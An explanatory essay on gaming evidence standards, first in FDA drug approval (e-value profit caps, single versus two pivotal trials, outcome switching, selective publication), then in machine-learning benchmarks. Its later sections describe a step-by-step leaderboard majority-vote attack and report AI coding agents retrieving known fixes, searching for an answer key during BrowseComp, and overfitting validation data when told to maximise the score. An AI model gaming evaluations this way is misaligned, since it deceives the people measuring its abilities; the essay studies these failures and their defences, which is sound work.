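Bates and colleagues propose to cap a company's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by the e-value. After a $10 million trial, a strong result would let the company earn up to $400 million and a moderate one up to $150 million. A useless drug would earn at most $10 million on average, which only covers the trial, so a company could not expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was useless. An effective drug that produced a strong result half the time and a moderate one 30% of the time would have an average cap of $245 million.

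Every rule that makes bluffing unprofitable has this form, because dividing the company's permitted profit by the cost of the trial gives an e-value. Bates and his co-authors also prove that such a rule gives the best worst-case result for a regulator who does not know how many drugs work. If bluffing is profitable and useless drugs are common enough, the useless drugs approved by luck do more harm than the effective ones do good.

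Under their scheme, the company can choose any valid e-value before the trial. Its best choice is an ordinary pass-or-fail test with a significance threshold equal to the trial's cost divided by the most the drug could earn. For a $10 million trial, the threshold would be 1% if the drug could earn $1 billion and 20% if it could earn only $50 million. The 20% threshold is far looser than usual, but a company still could not expect to profit from testing a drug it knew was ineffective.

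The FDA does not cap prices or profits, so the scheme is mainly useful for thinking about thresholds. The scheme also puts little weight on effective drugs that never reach patients. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts these as errors too and lets companies choose their trial sizes. A strict threshold can then deter companies from seeking approval for effective drugs with low expected revenue, such as those for rare diseases. In this model, the usual 0.05 threshold fits the median revenue in three major drug categories fairly well. That is reassuring about typical drugs but not about the most profitable ones, where companies are most tempted to bluff.

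### Companies that choose when to stop

A company that monitors its results during a trial may want to stop as soon as they look good, but stopping this way inflates the false-positive rate of an ordinary p-value. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the scheme to such companies. It uses an e-process, a running score that is a valid e-value whenever the company stops, even if the company decided when to stop by looking at the data. If the regulator caps the reward at the entry cost multiplied by the final score, a useless drug still can't make money on average.

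Regulators sometimes let a company start selling on interim evidence, which is harder to handle because the score may fall later and the regulator cannot take back profits already earned. One solution is to attach a fixed reward to each of several scores and grant it the first time the drug reaches that score. A useless drug has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching a score of 20, and at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If entry costs $10 million, the regulator could allow $100 million in profit at 20 and another $500 million at 100. For a useless drug, each reward is worth at most $5 million on average, so the two together are worth no more than the entry cost.

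In the model, companies pay only to enter, whereas in a real trial every additional patient costs money. An earlier version by Bates and colleagues allows for continuing costs but requires the number of rounds to be fixed in advance.

### From two pivotal trials to one

In February 2026, FDA leaders Prasad and Makary announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one pivotal trial and confirmatory evidence, instead of two pivotal trials. The two-trial standard dated from the 1960s, although since 1997 the law had allowed approval based on one trial with confirmatory evidence. According to *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, companies used to have to persuade the FDA that a second trial was unnecessary, and now the FDA needs a reason to ask for one.

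The usual standard for each trial is a two-sided p-value below 0.05 with the result in the drug's favour, which a useless drug achieves 2.5% of the time. The chance of doing so twice is 0.025², or 0.0625%. A company that is bluffing would pay for the second trial only if the first succeeded, so on average it would pay for 1.025 trials. Bluffing then pays if approval is worth more than 1.025 ÷ 0.000625, or 1,640, times the cost of one trial. The same calculation for other rules gives:

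| What the regulator requires | Chance that a useless drug passes | Bluffing pays above this multiple of one trial's cost | Payoff needed at $50 million a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trial at the usual standard | 2.5% | 40 | $2 billion |
| One trial with a false-positive rate of 0.5% | 0.5% | 200 | $10 billion |
| Success in both of two trials, second run only after a success | 0.0625% | 1,640 | $82 billion |
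| Success in either of two trials, second run only after a failure | 4.9% | 40 | $2 billion |

The rule in the last row has a real precedent. Bates and colleagues point out that the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after one significant trial and one non-significant one. They assume that pivotal trials cost $50 million in total and that an approved drug would earn $10 billion. They calculate that a company testing a placebo would then lose $44 million on average if both of two trials must succeed, but gain $444 million if one success is enough.

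Estimates of what a trial costs vary widely. Makary and Prasad give a range of $30 million to $150 million, according to *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026). At those costs, bluffing under a bare one-trial rule would become profitable once a drug's lifetime earnings reached a threshold between $1.2 billion and $6 billion, and many drugs earn that much. Under the two-trial rule, the threshold would be at least $49 billion.

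A bluffing company would also prefer a small trial, because a useless drug has the same chance of passing whatever the trial's size. Hossain and colleagues prove that in their model such a company always runs the smallest trial allowed. *From Signal to Certainty*, an article on trials in chronic lung disease, cites a cost of $5.9 million for a trial with 100 patients or fewer, and 40 times that is only $236 million. The FDA would probably refuse to approve a drug for a common disease based on so few patients, since it also needs enough data to judge safety.

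Few companies can be certain that a drug does nothing, so a long shot is a more realistic case. Suppose a drug has a 2% chance of working and each trial has 80% power. If one trial is required, testing the drug is profitable when approval is worth at least about 25 times the cost of a trial, and 60% of the long shots that pass are useless. If two are required, approval must be worth at least about 78 times the cost of a trial, and just under 5% of those that pass are useless. The second trial therefore deters long shots much less than it deters bluffing, but it catches most of the useless drugs that pass the first.

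### The FDA's case and the confirmatory evidence

Makary and Prasad accept that a second trial makes a lucky result much less likely, but they mainly argue that repeating a badly designed trial does not make it reliable. If the comparison treatment is poor or the company writes its analysis plan after seeing the data, even four studies can all be wrong.

The figure of 1,640 depends on false positives occurring independently and by chance. Suppose instead that a design flaw gives a useless drug a 30% chance of success in each trial. Bluffing then pays if approval is worth more than about three times the cost of a trial when one trial is required, or about 14 times when two are, so neither rule would deter much. But requiring a second trial cuts the chance of approving the drug from 30% to 9%. Design flaws are therefore a better argument for improving designs than for dropping the second trial,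 unless the money saved goes into a better first one.

The FDA's June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, notes that two identical trials share any hidden flaw, and that two trials with different designs can be more convincing. A company relying on one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence or a "highly persuasive" trial.

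Strong confirmatory evidence normally means data from related controlled trials. These may show, for example, that the drug worked at another stage of the same cancer, or that approved drugs that act in the same way worked in the same disease. Without such evidence, the trial itself should have a meaningful primary outcome, a broad patient population, a comparison with current standard care, few missing data and supportive results on other outcomes. If it does, early-phase studies may be enough confirmation.

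The draft warns that the usual 2.5% false-positive rate may be too high for a drug that seemed unlikely to work before the trial. According to figures that Bates and colleagues cite, every drug approved on one pivotal trial between 2012 and 2016, excluding those for cancer and rare diseases, had a p-value below 0.005. If the FDA keeps to a threshold near that, testing a drug that probably doesn't work in the hope of a false positive will be much less attractive than the 40-fold figure suggests. However, the draft sets no number, and the FDA may accept a looser threshold for severe or rare diseases. The incentive depends on profit relative to the cost of the trial, so companies could still be tempted to take the chance on an expensive drug for a rare disease, tested in a small trial.

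Requiring confirmatory evidence keeps out companies that have none. But a company often has this evidence before the pivotal trial starts, such as data on similar drugs, and it then faces the same 2.5% chance of a lucky result as it would without the requirement.

The policy partly reflects what the FDA was already doing. BioPharma Dive cites an analysis which found that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that the share of new drugs with three or more supporting trials fell from 59.1% in 2016 to 5.6% in 2024, when 69.4% had just one.

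The average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 to 1.39, but this figure is harder to trust. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* attributes a rise to 2.49 in 2023 to one drug with nine trials, without which the average would have been 1.85. One drug among roughly 55 approved that year could not raise a simple average that much, so the calculation probably gives extra weight to drugs with many registered studies.

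Until now, single-trial approvals have been most common for cancer and rare diseases. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive expects the new default to help companies in fields such as psychiatry, immunology and cardiology, which include some very large markets.

Former officials disagreed about the change. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque that the factors in the announcement were reasonable but that a short article could not cover all the clarifications needed. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, objected to the lack of both consultation and published evidence. Richard Pazdur, the longtime head of the FDA's cancer centre, cited the policy and the way it became public as one reason for leaving. Makary and Prasad had also left their posts by late July, when Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*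 (2026) appeared. The guidance was still a draft then, with comments due by 22 September.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as tumour size instead of survival. It often changes sooner than the outcome, so trials can be shorter and smaller.

Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats are the standard cautionary example. People with many irregular beats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that made these beats rarer. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, with placebo. Echt and co-authors reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs had reduced irregular beats, the surrogate measure, but increased deaths. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure,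 because irregular beats could predict death even if suppressing them did not prevent it.

For this reason, a company needs evidence that drugs which change the surrogate also change the outcome, ideally from trials of several drugs, and not just a correlation between the two among patients. Blood pressure meets this standard well for stroke. The FDA accepts such validated surrogates for ordinary approval. It also grants accelerated approval on surrogates that are only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. This is defensible for a deadly disease without good treatments, provided the company then runs a trial on the outcome itself and the FDA acts on the result. Aducanumab received accelerated approval because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The main dispute was whether clearing amyloid would slow patients' decline enough to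 matter.

### Comparators and non-inferiority margins

A drug looks better when it is tested against a weak alternative. A company could compare its migraine drug with an older one at half the usual dose, or with a treatment most doctors have abandoned. A placebo is a legitimate comparator when no good treatment exists, or when both groups also receive standard care. It may also be acceptable for a mild condition if patients can safely wait for treatment. A placebo trial can show that a drug works, but doctors who already have an effective drug need to know whether the new one is better.

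Some trials have no control group. In 2017 the FDA approved pembrolizumab for certain stomach cancers after a trial of 259 patients who all received it. *Randomization in phase II trials* reports that approval for this use was withdrawn five years later, after a randomized trial found no benefit in advanced stomach cancer. Trials without a control group are most convincing when the disease has a very predictable course and the effect is enormous, such as the disappearance of large tumours that never shrink on their own.

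A non-inferiority trial tries to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The company and regulator should agree beforehand on how much worse is acceptable, which is called the margin. Suppose the existing drug prevents two migraine headache days a month compared with placebo. With a margin of one day, the new drug passes if the trial rules out that it is more than one day worse, so it should still prevent at least one headache day a month. A margin of three days is more than the existing drug's whole benefit, so a drug that does nothing could pass if the trial were large enough.

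The reasoning also assumes that the older drug worked in this trial. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the two drugs will look similar, so careless conduct can help a company in a non-inferiority trial, whereas it usually hurts in a placebo trial. Non-inferiority trials make sense when giving a placebo would be unethical and earlier trials have consistently shown a large effect for the older drug. They are more useful if the new drug has another advantage, such as fewer side effects. Even then, the standard can slip over time if each new drug only has to keep half the benefit of the last. A reduction of two headache days can shrink to one and then to half a day.

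### Chosen patients and combined outcomes

Enrichment means choosing patients who are more likely to show a benefit. If a cancer drug blocks one mutated protein, it makes sense to test it only in patients with that mutation, because including everyone else would expose them to side effects without helping them. Enrichment is legitimate as long as the company seeks approval for the same kind of patient and doctors can identify them.

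A trial designed for approval becomes misleading when the approved use is broader than the trial. A company might exclude people over 70 or with kidney disease, who have more side effects, and then sell the drug mostly to them. It might also give everyone the drug for a few weeks and randomize only those who tolerated it. This design can show whether people who do well on the drug should continue, but it understates how often new patients will have to stop. In its draft, the FDA asks for trial populations that reflect the people who will take the drug, with exclusions only for scientific reasons.

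A composite outcome counts a patient as having an event if any of several things happens. Imagine a heart drug with these results, where each patient appears only once:

| First event | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | 20 |
| Heart attack | 30 | 30 |
| Hospital visit for chest pain | 100 | 60 |
| Any of these | 150 | 110 |

The company could truthfully announce a 27% reduction in "death, heart attack or hospital visits for chest pain", although the drug affected only the visits. Composite outcomes are reasonable when the components matter about equally and the drug is likely to affect them all in the same direction. They also let a trial with fewer patients detect effects on rare events. Readers still need the result for each component, and researchers have to choose the components before the data come in.

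### Switched outcomes and trial registration

A company can also change a trial's primary outcome, the one that decides whether the trial succeeded. It may have a good reason, such as a new measurement method or an original outcome that turns out to be too rare. The change is legitimate if the company makes it before anyone knows which treatment is doing better and discloses it in the final report. Changing the outcome after seeing the results by treatment group is p-hacking.

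Trial registration makes such switches visible, because a public entry states the primary outcome in advance. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of heart disease treatments funded by an American public institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance.

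The drop is large, but other things also changed over those decades. Standard treatment for heart disease improved, so a new drug had less room to help, and researchers may already have found the easiest successes. Kaplan and Irvin did not find that the use of placebos or co-funding by companies explained the drop. They also noted that about half of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If researchers had been free to choose among outcomes afterwards, they could have presented many of these trials as successes. This makes registration a plausible explanation for much of the drop, though a comparison of two periods can't establish how much.

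Registration does not prevent researchers from switching a trial's primary outcome if nobody checks the published paper against the registry entry. *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) found that only 147 of 323 published trials were adequately registered. Of those 147, 31% reported a different primary outcome from the one registered. The researchers could assess the effect of the change in 23 trials, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically significant result.

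Ten years later, Goldacre and co-authors (2019) audited 67 trials in five leading medical journals for the *COMPare* project. On average, each paper correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and included 5.4 added outcomes that were not identified as new. The team wrote to the journals about 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Some discrepancies were surely harmless, and many involved secondary outcomes that would not decide an approval. But the journals had publicly endorsed reporting standards that forbid undisclosed changes, and evidently did not enforce them.

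### Results across trial phases

Drug trials usually proceed in phases. Phase I mostly tests safety in a small group, phase II looks for a suitable dose and signs of benefit, and phase III supplies the pivotal evidence for approval. One might therefore expect the most p-hacking in phase III.

Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, examined the primary outcomes of nearly 5,000 phase II and III trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. They found no general cluster of p-values just below 0.05. Phase III had a larger share of significant results than phase II, but companies are more likely to continue with a drug whose early results were good. For large companies, this selection explained almost all of the difference.

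For small companies, part of the difference remained, and the number of their phase III results jumped just past the threshold. Selective reporting could produce this pattern. A small company may depend on a single drug, so a failure could ruin it, while a large one has other products and a reputation with regulators to protect. Some gaming may also not show up in the registry, since a company that chose a favourable comparator or surrogate endpoint can report a very small p-value without p-hacking.

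Overall, these results look much healthier than those of the economics papers that used instrumental variables. They fit the finding by Brodeur and his co-authors that randomized trials show little bunching. It probably also helps that companies must register these trials and post the results even if they don't publish a paper, though they often post late. Kaplan found that the average delay exceeded the one-year legal limit.

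### Trials that journals never published

The best-known comparison between a regulator's files and the medical literature concerns antidepressants. Companies had registered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA, whose reviewers judged each trial by its original protocol. Turner and co-authors (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, checked whether and how journals had reported these trials.

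| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The published papers reported positive results in 94% of trials, whereas the FDA had found positive results in 51%. The papers also overstated the drugs' average effect by about a third. It is unclear how much of this discrepancy arose because companies failed to submit papers and how much because journals rejected them, but rejection less easily explains the 11 trials whose papers presented a disappointing result as positive.

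The comparison also suggests that the drugs had some effect, because about half of the trials succeeded and useless drugs would have succeeded in only about 2.5%. Selective publication made modestly effective drugs look considerably better than they were. Reporting has since improved. In a 2022 follow-up on four newer antidepressants, Turner and co-authors found that journals had reported seven of 15 negative trials as negative. The other eight were unpublished or presented as positive.

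### What regulators see

FDA reviewers could judge the antidepressant trials more accurately, and spin in an abstract had little effect on them, because they had material that journals generally lacked. They knew about the unpublished trials, and they could tell from the protocols which outcome the company had chosen in advance. FDA statisticians can also obtain data on individual patients and rerun the analysis with different assumptions about those who dropped out. Inspectors can visit hospitals and compare a company's data with patients' records.

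Regulators can also look for problems that a p-value does not reveal. The FDA draft gives the example of a drug whose noticeable effects let patients work out which treatment they are taking. If the outcome is how far they can walk in six minutes, patients who know they are on the drug may try harder. According to the draft, such a trial may not be able to support approval, even though it was randomized and designed to be blind.

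Access to all the trials helps only if the regulator takes the failures into account. If a drug needed two successes to pass, regardless of how many trials the company ran, a useless drug tested in five trials would have about a 0.6% chance of passing, nearly ten times the chance with two trials. Under the 2026 draft, a well-run trial showing no effect could call the positive ones into question, and companies should submit conflicting evidence along with the rest. The one-trial default may make such conflicts rarer, since a company that stops after its first success won't run another trial that might contradict it.

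## Benchmarks and overfitting to a shared test

A machine-learning team can often test a method on a benchmark within hours, and as many times as it likes, whereas a drug company spends years and millions on trials before a regulator decides on its drug. Thousands of other teams use the same benchmark questions. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify new methods largely by beating the best previous benchmark score.

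### Training, validation and test data

To build its brain-scan program, the migraine team takes scans from patients with known outcomes and splits them into training, validation and test sets. It fits versions of the program with different settings to the training set, then uses the validation set to choose the best version. It scores that version on the test set only after choosing it.

The training score is nearly worthless as an estimate of the program's accuracy, because a program can memorize its training data. When Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained image classifiers on their own test items in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, every one scored 100%. The validation score is somewhat too high, because the version chosen for scoring best out of many is partly lucky. The test score is a fair estimate, because nothing in the program depends on the test scans. If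 the program is right for 80% of all patients, its score on 4,000 test scans will fall within about 1.2 percentage points of 80% in 95% of cases.

If the team looks at its test score, changes the program, tests it again, and keeps whatever helped, it is using the test set as a validation set and has no untouched data left. Gains that come from such feedback and vanish on fresh data are called adaptive overfitting. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a team can easily correct for multiple tests if it lists all its programs before scoring any of them. The usual corrections fail when each program depends on the scores of earlier ones, which is how people normally work.

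### Climbing a leaderboard by guessing

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how to keep a leaderboard accurate when contestants can submit again and again. One attack on an ordinary leaderboard requires no knowledge of the subject at all. Take a benchmark with 4,000 yes-or-no questions that reports the score of every submission:

1. Submit random answers 400 times. Each submission scores about 50%, give or take 0.8 points.
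2. Whenever a submission scores below 50%, flip all its answers. A score of 49.4% becomes 50.6%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of the 400 submissions now give.

After the flips, the average submission is right on 50.63% of the test questions. That is a tiny advantage, but a majority vote adds up 400 of them. On a typical question about 202.5 of the 400 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10, so the majority is right about 60% of the time. With k submissions and n questions,

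reported score ≈ Φ(√(2k ÷ πn))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. With 4,000 submissions the score would reach 79%.

The method still scores 50% on new questions. The attacker chose which submissions to flip based on their results on the 4,000 test questions, so the votes on any other question are still random guesses.

Picking the luckiest of the 400 submissions would give only about 52.3%. The attack does much better because it uses a little information from every score. Rounding the scores hardly weakens the attack, since the attacker only needs to know whether each score is above or below 50%. An honest team that combines its models that did well on the leaderboard is doing a milder version of the same thing.

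### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the previous best again. With a margin of three points, a random submission has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 53%, so the attacker would almost always get the same reply and couldn't tell which submissions to flip.

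In exchange, contestants learn little about most of their submissions, and the leaderboard cannot show real improvements smaller than the margin. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) explains why this trade-off helps. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately answer an unlimited series of adaptive questions. But competition organizers only need to know which model is best so far, which is a much easier problem.

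Dwork and her co-authors' reusable holdout is meant for an analyst who wants to check many findings, not only the best one. The analyst can use the training data freely but can access the holdout data (the test set) only through an algorithm. If a program scores 82% on the training data and 81% on the holdout, the algorithm reports only that the two scores are close. If the holdout score is 70% instead, the algorithm reports that the program has overfitted and gives the holdout score with random noise added.

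The number of checks the holdout can support grows exponentially with its size, as long as the analyst does not overfit too often. Each detected case of overfitting counts toward a limit. The analyst also gets only approximate scores. Somebody has to keep the data secret and run the algorithm, so a benchmark that anyone can download can't offer this protection.

### The rebuilt image tests and Kaggle

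After researchers had tuned image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both benchmarks (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the same sources and copied the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

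Accuracy fell on the new tests, as overfitting would predict, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Later models generally lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because later models came from more rounds of tuning on the original test. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an old method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each percentage point gained on the original test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

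Recht and his co-authors concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover almost exactly the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest new images. The difference in difficulty convincingly explains most of the drop, but it could still hide some overfitting. Better models might cope better with harder images, which would offset the loss of what they had gained by tuning to the original test.

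Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, randomly splits each test set into a public part, which determines the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, which determines the winner, so neither part should be harder than the other. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions and found little overfitting, even in one with more than 35,000 submissions. Among the top entries, the effect was typically below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or splits that were not truly random, and the paper suggested using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

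Kaggle contestants know that the private score decides who wins, so they have little reason to game the public one. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary work causes little overfitting, but weak evidence about what happens when people are rewarded for the public score.

More recently, Fregonara and her co-authors trained 36,000 models to measure the effect of openly choosing settings on the test set. Scores rose on all five benchmarks, but in 20 of the 24 main comparisons the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned this way. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, choosing on the validation set led to the same settings as choosing on the test set. Most runs tried only 30 random settings, so the optimization pressure was mild.

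### Why there was so little overfitting

One explanation is that researchers behave roughly like the Ladder. They ignore small differences and build on a method only when it clearly beats the best earlier one, so most scores don't affect what they do next.

Another reason a shared test set lasts is that the models tested on it are alike. When two image classifiers make nearly the same mistakes, chance raises or lowers their scores by nearly the same amount, so testing both gives fewer than two independent tries, as with the simulated p-hacker's correlated outcomes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) finds, both in theory and in experiments, that this similarity makes a test set last longer. Similar models can still improve on one another, because two that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 percentage points in accuracy.

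Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had an AI agent search for good models using validation scores, then compressed a description of its method to at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments). A new agent given only this description and the training data largely matched the original performance. A description that short can contain little information about the quirks of a particular validation set.

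They also limited the feedback to one bit per model, indicating whether it beat the previous best. The agent did as well as it had with full scores. Suppose it tests 50 models and seven of them set a new record, counting the first. Those records could be arranged in the sequence in about 14 million ways, which is few enough that 5,000 validation items guarantee, with high confidence, that the seventh record's score is within 4.7 points of its true value.

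This protection disappeared when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the result was more than 10% better on the validation data than on fresh data. The explanation therefore applies to people and agents looking for a better model, but not to those looking only for a better score.

The comparison with the Ladder also works less well for benchmarks that report many scores. A language model may be the best at mathematics, the safest or the cheapest, so many more submissions count as records and reveal something about the test. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove that, in the worst case, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions if the number of criteria is fixed. Once the number of criteria is itself about that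 logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from 10,000 submissions to a million would then require a test set ten times as large, compared with 1.5 times for a fixed number of criteria.

Researchers attacked four real language-model benchmarks with a method related to the majority-vote trick. For each question, a submission used the answer of one of two existing models, chosen at random. When the benchmark revealed a submission's task scores whenever no earlier submission had beaten it on every task, the attacker ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. This happened in 48% of trials when the benchmark revealed only new records in the overall score. The attacks were deliberate and most used 32,768 submissions, and it is unclear how often the same problem occurs in ordinary development.

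### Three faults behind a high score

Overfitting by researchers is only one reason why a high score can mislead. The migraine team's program might score 90% on the public benchmark for any of these reasons:

| Fault | What happened | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting by researchers | The team tried thousands of versions and kept the one with the best test score | New scans from the same hospitals |
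| Leakage of answers | The test scans and their outcomes were in the program's training data | New scans that nobody has published |
| A test of the wrong skill | The program recognizes which hospital made the scan, and patients at some hospitals respond more often | Scans from other hospitals |

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a program trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays that had learned to recognize hospitals where pneumonia was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Even a perfect re-test of the kind Recht and his co-authors ran would not reveal this fault, because new scans from the same hospitals contain the same clue to where they were taken.

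The reassuring evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle is about the first fault. Benchmarks for language models have more trouble with the other two.

### Contaminated training data

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of web text, which may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs in public software. A model gets a description of the bug and must change the code to pass hidden tests. But the official fix for each bug was already on the web. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description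 for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task from its ID number alone.

GPT-5 had the official solutions and up to 15 turns per task to get an answer from the models being tested, although a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's staff considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

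OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, users type in any question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. The test is hard to memorize because it has no fixed list of questions, but a company can still enter many models and publish the best result.

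Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test multiple versions of a model privately. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To measure the role of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. At that margin, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

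Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best one partly selects for quality, and trying several candidates before a release is normal. The practice was unfair because only some companies could do it and readers of the leaderboard didn't know. The same problem arises when a journal prints one significant result out of twenty. The size of the effect is less clear, because *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

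Companies with more models in the Arena collect more of its users' questions. When Singh and her co-authors raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. The Texarkana debate was about a similar problem, coaching pupils on items like those on the test.

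The paper discloses that many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Cohere had an interest in finding that its larger rivals had an unfair advantage, but the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Agents that look up the answer

A coding agent with internet access can look up a known fix even if it hasn't memorized it. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, June 2026) reports an audit by Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Usually the agent found the corrected code on the web. In 9% of attempts it searched the project's stored history, which still included the future fix in Cursor's copies of the tasks.

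Cursor then removed the history and blocked most of the internet:

| Model | Standard score | Score with the answers out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor has an interest in this finding, since the article also promotes Cursor's private benchmark. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible.

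If Opus retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, it did so on about 55% of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without help. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report a similar result from an audit of a different model. That model had copied the official solution on 351 tasks, and it still solved 237 of them after they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the code.

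Unlike the overfitting on ImageNet, this leakage changes rankings. On a related benchmark with several programming languages, Composer 2.5 scored 79.2% and GPT-5.4, at its xhigh setting, scored 79.0%. When the answers were inaccessible, Composer 2.5 scored 3.6 points lower than GPT-5.4.

Looking up an existing fix is sensible in everyday programming, and Jain accepts that some benchmarks should allow it. But it becomes a problem when readers take the score as a measure of how well a model can fix new bugs. Agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

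Blocking one website may not be enough to keep a model from finding a benchmark's answers. Rogero recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark, and looked for the answer key. Two of the 18 attempts succeeded.

### Tests that measured something else

Even with no leakage, a programming benchmark may not measure programming ability. The hidden tests in SWE-bench came from the original software projects, whose developers wrote them to check one particular fix. In one task, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A model that has memorized the official fix passes, even though a programmer's correct fix fails if it uses another name. OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

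SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of it. The best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top-scoring model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. It could have done so without leakage, because some of those tasks were too lenient, with tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

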